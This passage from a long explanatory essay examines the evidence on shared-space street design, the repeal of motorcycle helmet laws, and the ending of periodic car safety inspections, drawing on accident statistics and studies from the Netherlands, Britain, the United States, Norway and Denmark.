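| Kaden, Drachten | 1994–97 and 1999–2006 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 1 and 9 |
| Rijksstraatweg, Haren | 2000–02 and 2004–06 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 3 and 0 |

The fall in accidents at Laweiplein is too large to attribute to chance, and it happened while traffic grew from about 18,000 to 22,000 vehicles a day. Edquist and Corben count 2001 to 2003 as reconstruction, which makes the improvement even larger, with only four accidents in the following three years. But Laweiplein also changed from a junction with traffic lights into a roundabout. A roundabout makes every driver slow down and turn, and Gerlach and colleagues note that such a reduction is quite normal when a roundabout replaces signals. Nobody knows how much removing the signs and markings contributed.

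The Kaden is a better test of Monderman's idea because it did not become a roundabout. Its signals were removed in 1998, and about 15,000 vehicles a day now cross a level surface without signs. The accident rate hardly changed, but with only 20 accidents before and 37 after, the true effect could be anything from a fall of nearly half to a rise of more than half.

Injury accidents at the Kaden are more worrying. There was one in the four years before the change and nine in the eight years after it, all slight, and most of them involved cyclists. Suppose the true rate stayed the same. Each of the ten accidents then had a one-in-three chance of falling in the first four years, because those years make up a third of the total. The chance that one at most would do so is:

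(2/3)¹⁰ + 10 × (1/3) × (2/3)⁹ ≈ 0.10

A contrast this strong would occur about one time in ten even if the redesign had no effect. The number of cyclists may also have changed. About 7,000 bicycles a day use one arm of the junction, but without a count from before 1998 nobody can calculate the risk per cyclist.

In Haren, the Rijksstraatweg is a shopping street with about 8,000 vehicles a day. Its road and pavement are now level, although fences, trees and lamp posts still separate them in places. There were 9, 19 and 7 accidents in the three years before the conversion and 4, 6 and 7 in the three years after it. The year with 19 accidents accounts for much of the apparent improvement, since the other two earlier years averaged eight. The disappearance of injury accidents is also weak evidence, because if three such accidents were each equally likely to happen before or after the change,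 all three would happen before it one time in eight by chance.

### How the Kaden became a success story

A picture caption in Works That Work gives more favourable figures for the Kaden. It lists 30 collisions in the seven years before the redesign, four of them with injuries, and four collisions with no injuries in the next two years. That would be a fall from 4.3 collisions a year to 2.

The later figures match the yearly counts for 1999 and 2000, when the junction had four accidents and then none. Over the following six years it had 33, or 5.5 a year. The low counts in the first two years may have been luck, or drivers may have taken more care while the junction was new to them and relaxed as they got used to it. Either way, anyone who stopped counting in 2000 would have reported a success that did not last.

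Accidents at the Kaden did not decline, according to the same article, which cites research by Sjoerd Nota, a traffic engineer who designs such schemes. Nota blames the surrounding streets, which still had conventional rules, and the authorities later began to extend the approach to them. His explanation is plausible, because a driver arriving from an ordinary road may not adjust in time. It also makes the idea harder to test, because almost any junction with disappointing results has conventional streets nearby.

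Supporters have made other claims that the records do not confirm. Ben Hamilton-Baillie, the British urban designer who promoted shared space with Monderman, wrote that speeds and serious accidents had fallen at a redesigned junction in the Dutch town of Oosterwolde, but gave no source. Edquist and Corben found eight accidents without injury in the five years before the redesign, and eight without injury and one with a serious injury in the three years after it. In the English town of Ashford, a councillor said in 2010 that the redesigned ring road had had no accidents, but police recorded three crashes there in 2009 and three in 2010.

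### What the collision reviews found

Edquist and Corben collected accident figures for 18 streets and junctions, mostly in the Netherlands and Britain, and found that crash rates were not consistently higher or lower than on comparable conventional streets. The most impressive case was Christiansfeld in Denmark, where the central junction had averaged three crashes a year that killed or seriously injured someone. It had none in the three years after the town removed the conventional signs and controls, though regression to the mean may explain part of the drop.

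A Norwegian meta-analysis of 24 sites from ten studies estimated that crashes fell by 17 percent on average, with a margin of error from a 40 percent reduction to a 14 percent increase. Only six of the sites were true shared spaces, and their results differed too much for the analyst to combine them. Some of the others had kept their signals and separate pavements, including Kensington High Street in London, which removed railings and signs but added pedestrian crossings.

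Most of these studies are simple before-after comparisons, and they depend on records that usually leave out accidents that don't involve a motor vehicle. If a cyclist rides close to the shopfronts to avoid the cars and hits a pedestrian, or someone trips over a bench, the collision count stays the same.

Later reviews have not settled whether shared space is safer. Transport Scotland's *Appendix A*, a literature review that Edinburgh Napier University completed in 2019, calls the evidence on accidents mixed. *Is Shared Space a safe solution for pedestrians and cyclists?*, by the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV, states that nobody has scientifically established whether shared space is safer for these two groups than a conventional street. SWOV wants a proper evaluation before towns introduce it widely.

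### Counting near misses in an Italian village

Some researchers count traffic conflicts, or near misses, instead of accidents. Orsini, Batista and colleagues (2023), in *Before-after safety analysis of a shared space implementation*, filmed a street by a kindergarten in Sambruson di Dolo, a village of about 5,000 people near Venice. They recorded the morning and afternoon peaks on one day in October 2017 and one day in November 2020, before and after the street became a shared space.

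For each meeting between a vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist, they calculated how soon the later of the two would reach the point where their paths crossed if both kept their speed and direction. An encounter counted as a conflict if this time fell below a threshold, which they set at 1.6 seconds for the first day and 1.7 for the second. They then fitted a curve to the conflicts to estimate how often the time would shrink to zero, which means a crash:

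expected crashes = n × 2^(−k)

Here n is the number of conflicts, and k is larger when very close calls are rarer. The first day had eight conflicts and a k of 10.9, which gives 0.0043 expected crashes. The second day had five conflicts and a k of 11.3, which gives 0.0020. The estimated crash risk fell by 53 percent.

This evidence is weak. Even if conflicts were equally likely before and after, more than half the time 13 of them would split eight to five or more unevenly. Vehicle traffic through the shared area was also 19 percent lower on the second day, perhaps partly because of the pandemic. Orsini and colleagues present the village as a test of their method and warn that the annual crash rates they derive from it are far from reliable.

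The village had also added a 20 km/h limit and a raised pedestrian crossing outside the shared area, and the crossing produced the clearest change. Vehicle speeds there almost halved. Drivers let the pedestrian or cyclist go first in 41 percent of encounters near it, up from 16 percent. Inside the shared area, where drivers were supposed to give way out of courtesy, they did so no more often than before. They drove through much of it at a steady speed of about 26 km/h, above the new limit, and they took a sharp bend faster than they used to because removing the pavement had widened the road.

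### Who gives way, and who stays away

In local newspaper surveys that Edquist and Corben describe, respondents rated traffic safety at Laweiplein lower in 2005, after its redesign, than in 2000. The samples were small (135 and 186 people) and self-selected. Ratings fell most among cyclists, drivers and people over 60, and people over 60 made up a larger share of the second survey. Even so, safety ratings fell although the accident count had also fallen. Respondents were much happier about congestion after the redesign.

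Pedestrians have reason to be uneasy about negotiating with drivers, because a misjudgment that only dents a car can kill a pedestrian. Researchers filmed Elwick Square in Ashford, which has almost no markings and carries about 11,000 vehicles a day. When a pedestrian and a vehicle were in each other's way, the pedestrian gave way first in 72 percent of encounters and waited until the traffic had gone in 52 percent. Most people took a longer route to reach the informal crossings. Pedestrians may fare better on a quieter street. *A discrete choice model for solving conflict situations between pedestrians and vehicles* (2017) analysed video from a shared street in Hamburg and found that drivers and pedestrians often let each other go first out of courtesy.

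Blind people lose the most, because they cannot make eye contact with drivers and many use the kerb to tell where the pavement ends. In a Dutch field trial that Transport Scotland describes, blind participants strayed into the road without knowing it 28 times at shared-space locations and eight times at conventional ones. Those with guide dogs had the most difficulty, although only five took part. Participants with some remaining sight managed about as independently as on ordinary streets.

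Older pedestrians walk and react more slowly and find it harder to judge the speed of an approaching car. Children under about ten rely on rules to cross a road, and a shared street has few. People who can walk only a short distance may lose the parking space that let them reach the shops, and buses and taxis are harder to board without a raised kerb.

Some people avoid shared surfaces. In a 2010 survey of 500 visually impaired people in Britain, 61 percent had experience of a shared surface. Of these, 44 percent said they sought other routes and another 18 percent were reluctant to use the area. Among people who had used one, 7 percent reported an accident and 42 percent a near miss.

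Such avoidance can make a street look safer than it is. Suppose 100 blind people use a street regularly, and 44 of them stop after a redesign. If the risk to each remaining person rises by half, accidents among blind pedestrians still fall by 16 percent, because 0.56 × 1.5 = 0.84. The council would record an improvement, although the redesign had made the street more dangerous for the blind people who still used it and driven many of the others away. To detect this, the council would have to count how many blind people used the street before and after the redesign.

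### The designers' replies

Designers see some discomfort as part of the method, since people who feel entirely safe stop paying attention. The Shared Space project acknowledged the public's unease and described the task as balancing the feeling of safety against actual improvements in safety. This is a fair answer to people who feel nervous but cross safely, but it does not help those who are so nervous that they stop coming. The theory also depends on drivers feeling uncertain, not pedestrians.

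They also point to benefits other than safety. Average delays at Laweiplein fell from 53 seconds per vehicle to between 26 and 35, because slow, continuous movement wastes less time than waiting at a red light. In Auckland, New Zealand, a study that *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) cites found that more pedestrians came to the city centre after the redesign and that they stayed longer. One expert involved there said the city didn't build its shared spaces to improve safety, but did design them to be no less safe than a conventional street. That claim is more modest than Monderman's, and the Dutch accident counts are consistent with it but too small to confirm it.

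Designers proposed textured paving and a few traditional crossings for blind people, but most blind people did not accept that these made the streets safe, according to Global Cycling Network's *Anarchy, utopia, and failure*. In Hereford, England, however, focus groups that included blind and partially sighted people generally felt that a redesigned street had become safer because the traffic was slower. Their main complaint was a low, uneven kerb that people tripped over. Elsewhere, residents got the old arrangements restored, and Works That Work reports that zebra crossings have returned to some schemes in Drachten and Haren.

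### Britain's pause

The British government issued guidance on building shared spaces in 2011. In July 2018, after complaints from disabled people, it used its Inclusive Transport Strategy to ask local authorities to pause new level-surface schemes, where the road and pavement are the same height. It also withdrew the 2011 guidance.

In *Shared space schemes*, a letter to local authorities that September, the ministers Malthouse and Ghani (2018) explained that the request concerned busy places such as high streets and town centres. Quiet residential streets could still have level surfaces, and schemes that had already reached the planning application stage could go ahead. Councils could also still remove signs, traffic lights and formal crossings as part of other traffic schemes, although the ministers stressed that blind people particularly need formal crossings. The pause was therefore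 aimed at the loss of the kerb, a physical guide, and left councils to decide whether to remove signals.

The ministers promised research to inform new advice, and the Transport Scotland review was the first stage. It found broad agreement that if a street has no kerb, people must be able to detect by foot or with a cane where the traffic begins. It also found good support for pedestrian-only strips along the buildings, and it urged councils to consult disabled people before settling the detailed design. In laboratory tests at University College London, all 36 participants detected kerbs higher than 60 millimetres, but the edges that worked for blind people generally caused problems for people with limited mobility.

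## Motorcycle helmets after the duty to wear them was repealed

A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet mainly risks injuring himself, whereas someone who misjudges a gap in a shared street often injures someone else. Self-interest therefore has a better chance of replacing the rule here than in most cases. Thirty-three US states have repealed laws that required every rider to wear a helmet. Many riders kept wearing one after repeal, but many others stopped, and head injuries rose. The effect on deaths is harder to measure, partly because more people took up riding.

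### How the laws came and went

The federal government prompted most of these laws. A 1967 safety standard required states to make all motorcyclists wear helmets, and 22 states had such universal laws by the end of that year (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000, *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal in Arkansas and Texas*). By 1975, 47 states had them (Peng, Vaidya and colleagues, 2017, *Universal Motorcycle Helmet Laws to Reduce Injuries*). Congress then ended the government's power to withhold highway money from states without a universal law, and the repeals began. By August 2026, only 17 states still had one (Jalopnik, *Republican Plan To Ban DC Helmet Laws*). Another 30 had a partial law and three had none.

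A partial helmet law keeps the duty for some riders, usually those under 18 or 21, beginners, or people without medical insurance. Since July 2000, Florida has let riders aged 21 and over go without a helmet if they carry at least $10,000 of medical cover. Michigan set the same age in April 2012 and required a motorcycle licence and $20,000 of extra insurance. Fox News also lists a safety course among Michigan's conditions.

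These conditions are hard to enforce because a police officer can see from a distance that a rider has no helmet, but not the rider's age, licence or insurance.

### Florida: more riders and more head injuries

In 1998 nearly every rider in Florida wore a helmet, but an estimated 35 percent wore one that did not meet the federal standard. By 2002, 47 percent wore a proper helmet, 6 percent a substandard one and 47 percent none, according to *Evaluation of the Repeal of the All-Rider Motorcycle Helmet Law in Florida* (Ulmer and Northrup, 2005), a study for the federal road safety agency. Proper helmet use therefore fell from 65 to 47 percent, much less than total helmet use, which fell from nearly 100 to 53 percent. A Missouri rider similarly told St. Louis Public Radio (2021) that before his state's repeal many people wore what was essentially a plastic helmet.

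Motorcyclist deaths in Florida rose 81 percent, from 515 in 1997–99 to 933 in 2001–03, compared with a 48 percent rise nationally. But the number of registered motorcycles also grew by about a third. The table compares the 30 months before and after the repeal and divides each change by the growth in registrations.

| Florida | Change in number | Change per registered motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | +55% | +16% |
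| Hospital admissions | +40% | +5% |
| Admissions for head injury | +82% | +36% |

The increase in motorcycles can account for most of the rise in admissions, but not for the much larger rise in head injuries. One would expect this pattern if riders crashed about as often as before but fewer wore helmets.

The effect on deaths is less certain. Ulmer and Northrup estimated that deaths were 24 percent higher than registrations would predict, but they compared the 2002 count with an expected average for the whole period after the repeal. Comparing the actual average for that period with the expected one gives the 16 percent in the table. They also modelled monthly deaths, using neighbouring Georgia, which kept its universal law, as the comparison. They attributed 9.1 extra deaths a month to the repeal and found no significant change in Georgia. That is about 109 deaths a year, as much as the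 entire rise, so none of it is left to attribute to the extra motorcycles. The model used annual registration figures, which jumped at about the same time as the law changed, so it could hardly separate the two effects. Deaths had also begun to climb in the first half of 2000, before the repeal took effect.

Measuring deaths per 1,000 riders involved in crashes avoids relying on registration counts. In *Florida's weakened motorcycle helmet law*, Kyrychenko and McCartt (2006) found that this rate rose from 30.8 in 1998–99 to 38.8 in 2001–02, an increase of 26 percent. They adjusted for factors including the riders' age and sex.

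Hospital charges for motorcyclists with head injuries rose from $21 million to $44 million, adjusted for inflation, and the average charge per case rose from $34,518 to $39,877. Only about a quarter of these patients had bills of roughly $12,000 or less, so the required $10,000 of insurance did not cover the full bill for most of them. About a fifth of the bills went to public and charitable sources, and another 16 percent went to patients with little or no insurance.

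### Michigan: head injuries rose, but deaths did not

Carter, Buckley and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Michigan's Partial Repeal of the Universal Motorcycle Helmet Law*, compared the year before the repeal with the year after it. They used police reports on 7,235 riders in crashes and hospital records for 1,094 of the injured riders, but did not compare Michigan with another state.

| Michigan | Year before | Year after |
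|---|---|---|
| Riders in crashes who wore a helmet | 93.7% | 71.1% |
| Riders in crashes who died | 3.3% (117) | 3.2% (116) |
| Hospital patients with a head injury | 43.4% | 49.6% |
| Hospital patients who needed neurosurgery | 3.7% | 6.5% |

After the repeal in Michigan, roadside observers estimated helmet use at about 75 percent, compared with 65 to 66 percent in Texas and Kentucky. The figures come from *Head injuries rise as riders ditch helmets in Michigan*, published by IIHS, the insurers' road safety institute that funded the study.

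The flat death count is weak evidence that the repeal was harmless. After adjusting for alcohol, speed limits and other factors, Carter and colleagues found that riders without a helmet had 1.84 times the odds of dying in a crash. If that ratio is right, the fall in helmet use should have raised deaths by about 18 percent:

(0.711 + 0.289 × 1.84) / (0.937 + 0.063 × 1.84) ≈ 1.18

That means about 21 deaths beyond the original 117. But chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such yearly counts by about 16, so an increase of this size could easily go undetected in a single year's data. The study's margin of error runs from a 25 percent fall in the odds of death to a 27 percent rise.

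The death rate among helmeted riders also fell, from 3.2 to 2.2 percent, probably more because the mix of riders changed than because helmets improved. Helmet use fell most among drunk riders, from 84 to 45 percent of those in crashes. When dangerous riders leave the helmeted group, its death rate falls even if nobody rides more safely. Crashes after the repeal also happened on roads with slightly lower speed limits.

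Visitors from other states do not explain the result. Carter and colleagues cite research that found 18 percent more deaths among out-of-state riders in states without a universal helmet law. In Michigan, however, out-of-state motorcycles made up the same share of those in crashes after the repeal as before. This is also evidence that the repeal did not attract the tourists Michigan's lawmakers had hoped for.

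Peng and colleagues mention early reports on Michigan that reached a different result, finding increases in both total deaths and deaths per crash. Pennsylvania repealed its law in 2003, and deaths there rose from 134 in 2002 to 205 in 2005, according to *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*. Yet Carter and colleagues cite research that found more deaths from head injury in Pennsylvania but no change in total deaths per registered motorcycle. More riding can raise the total without raising the rate, and deaths from other injuries can hide a change in deaths from head injury.

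### What Michigan's hospitals paid

In the newest evaluation, Johnson and colleagues studied the treatment costs of 19,685 hospital patients from 2009 to 2015, comparing Michigan with Wisconsin, Minnesota, Kansas and Colorado. The repeal was associated with an extra $5,785 in costs per patient, or 26 percent, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Repeal of Universal Motorcycle Helmet Laws Linked to 26% Increase* (2026). An earlier insurance study found that the size of medical claims rose 22 percent relative to neighbouring states.

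The comparison states make this stronger evidence on cost than Carter and colleagues' study is on deaths, because a general rise in hospital prices would affect all five states. But the figure is an average per patient, so it cannot show whether more people were hurt. It also excludes riders who died, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Motorcycle helmet repeal linked to 26% rise in crash-related hospital costs*.

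An increase of $5,785 that amounts to 26 percent implies an average of about $28,000 after the repeal, well above Michigan's $20,000 insurance requirement.

### Evidence from many states

Peng and colleagues reviewed 60 American studies. After a repeal, helmet use fell by a median of 39 percentage points. Total deaths rose by 42 percent and deaths per registered motorcycle by 24 percent. Injuries per registered motorcycle rose by only 8 percent, which fits the pattern in Florida, where crashes were similar but had worse results.

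The review also found that when states introduced universal helmet laws, deaths per registered motorcycle fell by a median of 29 percent. A general trend towards more dangerous riding could explain a rise in deaths after repeals, but not this fall. Most of the individual studies are still open to doubt, and many have no comparison group.

Results also differ from state to state. Ulmer and Northrup found significant increases in deaths after the repeals in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas, but not in Arkansas. Louisiana repealed its law in 1999 and restored it in 2004, but the death rate did not return to its old level, according to *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries*. Something other than the repeal may have contributed to the increase in Louisiana.

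The same caution applies to Missouri, which repealed its helmet law in 2020. KCUR (2024) reported that the state's transportation department counted a record 174 motorcyclist deaths in 2023, up 47 percent from 2020. The department had forecast 40 to 45 extra deaths, but without a comparison state, its count can't show how much of the rise was due to the repeal.

In *The human cost of allowing unhelmeted motorcycling in the United States*, Teoh (2025) estimates that universal helmet laws in every state would have saved about 22,000 more lives between 1976 and 2022. The estimate is calculated from death counts and helmet use, so it doesn't show whether people ride more, or more carefully, after a repeal. Ultimate Motorcycling's *"Unhelmeted" Study Claims 22k Motorcycle Deaths*, a critique in a riders' magazine, accepts that helmets probably reduce deaths but argues that the case should rest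 on deaths from head and neck injuries. In Florida, deaths among motorcyclists admitted to hospital with a head injury as the main diagnosis rose from 52 in the 30 months before the repeal to 115 in the 30 months after it, far more than the growth in registrations could explain.

### Do riders take more care without a helmet?

Some opponents of helmet laws argue that helmets make riders feel safe and take more risks. If so, riders who stop wearing them after a repeal might ride more carefully, and this risk compensation could offset the lost protection. A helmet reduces the risk of death in a crash by an estimated 42 percent, so a rider without one would need to have 42 percent fewer crashes to face the same risk.

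Crash figures from Michigan and Florida show no reduction that large. If the Michigan riders who gave up their helmets had reduced their crashes by 42 percent, the state's total should have fallen by about a tenth or more. Instead, the number of riders in crashes rose from 3,594 to 3,641. In Florida, Ulmer and Northrup's figures imply about 211 motorcycle crashes per 10,000 registered motorcycles in 1999 and 209 in 2001. Florida's injury rate had been falling for years before the repeal, and fell more slowly afterward.

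Neither state measured how far people rode, so an increase in riding could have obscured some added caution. Crashes without a helmet may also be more likely to be reported to the police because they cause more injuries. It is therefore possible that more careful riding made up for a little of the lost protection, but very unlikely that it made up for all of it, particularly since many of the riders who stopped wearing helmets were too drunk to ride carefully.

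### The young riders whom the law still covered

Florida still required riders under 21 to wear helmets, but 101 of them died in 2001–03, compared with 35 in 1997–99. The share of those killed who were not wearing a helmet rose from 26 to 45 percent. Growth in riding may explain part of the increase in deaths, but not the change in helmet use.

South Carolina, which has a partial law, has the same problem. HealthDay, describing a 2025 study, reported that 33 percent of young riders in crashes there had no helmet, compared with 10 percent in North Carolina, where the law is universal. Stephanie Jensen, who led the study, thinks young riders question the need for a helmet when they see adults without one. Weak enforcement is another likely reason. Either way, giving adults a choice also weakened a protection that lawmakers had meant to keep for the young.

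### The argument for choice

Supporters of repeal can accept all these figures and still favour it. They can argue that adults may decide which risks are worth taking, especially when they bear most of the harm. The state already lets adults ride motorcycles, which are far more dangerous than cars, because it respects their reasons for riding. A rider who knows the danger and prefers to feel the wind in his face has, on this argument, not made a mistake for the law to correct. The Missouri rider wanted the state to give people sobering statistics when they get their licence and then leave the decision to them.

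Opponents of helmet laws often argue both that helmets should be a personal choice and that their effectiveness is uncertain, as Peng and colleagues note. Accident data cannot refute the first argument, because it is about who should decide. The claim that repeal leaves safety unchanged, however, is factual, and the evidence is against it.

The argument for choice is weakest where other people bear the consequences. Patrick Johnson, who led the Michigan cost study, objects that people who see helmets purely as a matter of freedom overlook who pays for injured riders' care. Motor insurance was not the main payer for about a third of the patients in his study, so public programmes or hospitals often bore the cost. The extra hospital spending in Michigan was about $6.4 million a year in 2025 dollars, or less than a dollar per resident, though this leaves out rehabilitation and long-term care.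 A state could deal with the cost by requiring much more insurance instead of a helmet, but that would not help young riders or the families of those who die.

In 2026, Representative Derrick Van Orden and Senator Tim Sheehy introduced the "Ride in Freedom Act", bills to repeal the helmet rule in Washington, D.C. Van Orden's spokesperson told the Washington Post that success there would open a larger conversation about the federal role in helmet laws nationwide. That November, safety groups urged Congress to reject the bills, arguing that the city's elected government should decide, as Austin (2026) reports in *Congress Should Oppose Bills That Would Repeal Motorcycle Helmet Requirement in DC*. Seven motorcyclists had died in the city so far that year and 68 in the past ten years.

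## Car inspections and pilot medicals handed back to owners and pilots

When a state repeals car inspections, owners must still keep their cars roadworthy, and only the regular check by a mechanic disappears. Repealing a helmet law, by contrast, removes the duty to wear a helmet. Similarly, many American private pilots have not needed a medical certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 2017, but they must still be fit to fly. The best studies of car inspections suggest that they prevent few or no accidents. Pilots without the certificate have about as many accidents per hour flown as pilots with one, but illness causes so few crashes that this comparison is weak evidence of the certificate's effect.

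### What the inspection is for

Pennsylvania has required car inspections since 1929. Once a year a mechanic checks the brakes, tyres, steering, suspension, lights and other parts, and certifies the car only after the owner has had any faults repaired. In 1973 the federal government tried to extend such programmes to every state, but gave up in 1976 after the states objected. Of the 32 states with inspections that year, 18 had dropped them by 2020, according to *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities* (2023).

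An inspection costs an American driver about $24 to $55, according to Hoagland and Woolley's *It's No Accident* (2018). Opponents call this an indirect tax. Supporters include garages that earn money from inspections and legislators who worry about careless owners. Utah state representative Jim Dunnigan said many of his constituents would drive until their brakes fell off. Most owners have good reason to repair failing brakes without an order from the state. But worn tyres are easier to ignore, and a car that cannot stop may hit somebody else.

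### Norway's randomised experiment

Martín-delosReyes, Lardelli-Claret and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Periodic Vehicle Inspection on Road Crashes and Injuries*, searched for studies that followed individual vehicles or drivers. Only six met their standards, and only one of these was an experiment. Stein Fosser, of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, ran it from 1986 to 1990 with about 204,000 cars first registered between 1978 and 1980. Chance decided how often the authorities would inspect each car:

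- about 46,000 cars had an inspection every year for three years;
- another 46,000 had one inspection, in 1986;
- about 112,000 had none.

The inspected cars were in better technical condition than the others, but over four years the three groups had similar accident rates and similarly severe damage. Berger, a doctoral student in sociology, writes in *L'efficacité du contrôle périodique des véhicules*, a review of the Norwegian research, that with so many cars, any difference above 3 percent would have been statistically significant.

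Fosser's trial could have missed a benefit smaller than that. Vehicle defects help cause an estimated 3 to 19 percent of crashes in developed countries. If inspections prevented half of these, total crashes would fall by 1.5 percent at the low estimate, too little for even this trial to detect, and by 9.5 percent at the high estimate, which the trial would almost certainly have detected.

The cars without periodic inspections were also subject to random roadside inspections. Martín-delosReyes and colleagues point out that Norwegian inspectors stopped up to 20 percent of all vehicles each year for these. The trial therefore tested whether periodic inspections add anything to roadside ones. A country that abolished both might get a different result.

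Some cars missed their scheduled inspections, which made the groups more alike than Fosser had planned. He counted accidents from insurance claims. Owners of old cars often lack cover for damage to their own vehicle, so some crashes with no other party may be missing. He found no sign in his tests that this distorted the comparison.

### How New Jersey compares with a synthetic New Jersey

New Jersey ended its car safety inspections in August 2010. Hoagland and Woolley estimated the effect by comparing New Jersey with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states. They used federal records of every fatal road accident in the United States from 2000 to 2015, which show whether a car failure contributed.

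They assigned each accident to the states where the vehicles were registered, because those states' inspection laws applied to the cars. A collision in Wyoming between a car from Utah and a car from Colorado counted for Utah and Colorado. They then calculated three figures for each state: all road deaths per head, deaths per head in accidents involving car failure, and the share of fatal accidents that involved car failure.

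The next step was to choose the comparison states. The candidates were 16 states that had required inspections throughout the period. A computer program chose weights that made the average resemble New Jersey before the repeal, both in the outcome itself and in things like the share of accidents in urban areas. For yearly deaths from car failure, this gave:

synthetic New Jersey = 0.414 × Massachusetts + 0.320 × Virginia + 0.261 × Rhode Island + 0.005 × Louisiana

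Between 2000 and 2009, this mixture had a correlation of 0.78 with the real New Jersey, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together. Neighbouring Pennsylvania alone would have made a poor comparison because its correlation was −0.39, so it tended to move in the opposite direction.

After the repeal, deaths from car failure in New Jersey were slightly lower than in the synthetic state, but the difference was not statistically significant. Total deaths and the share of accidents involving car failure did not rise significantly. The gap between the real and the synthetic state also did not grow over the five years, as it might have if the harm appeared gradually as cars wore out.

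Hoagland and Woolley then ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation for each state that had kept its inspections as if it had dropped them when New Jersey did. If the repeal had been dangerous, New Jersey should have stood out from these states, but its gap was well within their range. They also removed one comparison state at a time and tried false repeal dates, with the same result. In a simpler comparison with three groups of nearby states, two groups showed no effect. The third, made up of Pennsylvania, Delaware and New York, suggested that the repeal had reduced deaths from car failure, a result the two economists attributed to a poor match.

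Another possible distortion was the federal "Cash for Clunkers" programme, which paid people across the country to replace old cars in the summer of 2009. Newer cars could have hidden the harm from the repeal, but New Jersey's drivers did not buy more of them under the programme than drivers in the average comparison state.

The study's main weakness is the small number of relevant fatal accidents. Before the repeal, cars registered in New Jersey were in about 1,050 fatal accidents a year. If car failure contributed to 3 percent of them, as it did nationally, it was a factor in about 31 a year, or 157 in five years. A 10 percent increase would add about 16 accidents over five years, while chance alone typically changes such a total by 12 or 13. The study can therefore provide evidence against a large increase, but not against a modest one.

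Police records may also understate the role of car defects, because officers at the scene lack the means to identify every one, according to research cited by Martín-delosReyes and colleagues. If worn tyres helped to cause a crash on a wet road and the officer recorded only the rain, the crash would be missing from the car-failure figures. Any deaths would still count towards the total, but a small effect is harder to detect in that figure.

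### Studies that favour inspections

*The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities* found, by contrast, that states with inspections had 5.5 percent fewer deaths per 100,000 registered passenger vehicles from 1980 to 2015, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 10.6 percent. It compared each state's death rate in years with and without inspections, after removing changes common to all states. The paper covers many repeals besides New Jersey's. But states do not drop inspections at random, and other changes in the same states at about the same time may have affected deaths. A further analysis designed to account for this also linked inspections to fewer deaths.

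The 5.5 percent estimate is hard to reconcile with New Jersey's experience. If inspections reduce deaths by that much, ending them should raise deaths by about 5.8 percent. Car failure contributes to only about 3 percent of road deaths, so if all the extra deaths came from recorded car failures, deaths involving such failures would almost triple. New Jersey saw nothing close to that increase. Either the police miss most of the defects that inspections would correct, or the real effect is nearer the bottom of the estimated range.

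Several older studies also found a benefit. In the 1970s, inspected cars in Huntsville, Alabama, had a 9.1 percent lower crash rate, but their owners had volunteered for the inspections and may have been more careful than others. In New Zealand, cars with six-monthly inspections had an 8 percent lower crash rate than cars with annual ones, after adjustment for age. But the six-monthly rule applied only to older cars, so that estimate depends heavily on the adjustment.

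A New Zealand study from the 1980s found that accident rates were lowest just after an inspection and rose over the following weeks. Olesen, Øhlenschlæger and colleagues (2023), in *Effekten af periodisk syn på ulykkesrisikoen* ("The effect of periodic inspection on accident risk"), looked for the same pattern in Denmark, where cars need an inspection every two years from the age of four. They compared 72,089 cars in crashes with five other cars each, of the same age, weight and make, and adjusted for distance driven. Overall, the time since the last inspection did not affect the risk. Cars were 3 percent more likely to crash three to six months after an inspection than just after one, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Cars over ten years old benefited no more than newer ones.

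The Danish study included only cars whose owners had kept to the inspection schedule, so it cannot show what people would do if inspections were repealed. About a third of the vehicles in crashes also had no registration number in the data, which may have hidden part of the effect.

### Why it is not enough that defective cars crash more

People who defend inspections often cite evidence that defects are dangerous. Murphy and colleagues (2018) found that Texas crashes from 2015 to 2017 were 3 to 3.5 times as likely to be fatal if they involved a vehicle with a recorded defect, according to *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities*.

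This comparison covers only vehicles that crashed, so it reflects how severe the crashes were, not how often they happened. Defective cars also tend to be older, and older cars protect people less. According to federal figures cited by Hoagland and Woolley, drivers of cars built before 2000 are 71 percent more likely to die in an accident than drivers of cars built after 2010. Police may also look harder for defects after someone has died. Finally, Texas required inspections throughout those years, so the cars had these defects despite the programme.

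Defective cars may also crash more often because careless drivers are more likely to have them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drivers are careless and have a 10 percent chance of a crash each year, while the other 900 have a 5 percent chance. Half of the careless drivers have a defective car, but only a tenth of the others do. The 140 defective cars then have 9.5 crashes a year on average, a rate of 6.8 percent, and the 860 sound cars have 45.5, a rate of 5.3 percent. Defective cars crash 28 percent more often, although in this example the defects cause no crashes and repairing every car would prevent none.

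In a study of Auckland drivers, those in hospital after a crash had 2.7 times the odds of lacking a valid inspection certificate, compared with drivers picked at random on the road. Martín-delosReyes and colleagues consider an effect this large implausible because defects cause so few crashes. One possible explanation is that drivers who ignore the inspection deadline also tend to ignore other rules.

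A second Norwegian study, by Peter Christensen and Rune Elvik (2007), examined separately how inspections affect defects and how defects affect accidents. By then Norway had adopted the European system of inspecting cars every two years from their fourth year. The study matched the inspection results of 253,098 cars with claims at a large insurer. According to Berger, cars with defects had a 3 percent higher accident rate. Inspections greatly reduced the number of defects, so accidents should have fallen slightly. Instead, the accident rate was 2.6 percent higher after one inspection, which could be chance, and 8.4 percent higher after two, which probably wasn't.

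Christensen and Elvik suggested that neglected cars belong to people who also drive carelessly, or that drivers take more risks once their car has passed, which is known as risk compensation. They called both explanations speculation. If risk compensation is the cause, drivers might take more care after a repeal. The study had no uninspected group, so something else that changed over the years may have caused the increase.

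Inspections prevent crashes only if they find dangerous defects that the owner would otherwise have left unrepaired, the repairs last, and drivers don't cancel out the gain by taking more risks. The Norwegian studies support the claim that inspections get cars repaired, but not that inspections reduce crashes.

### Texas, New Hampshire and Vermont

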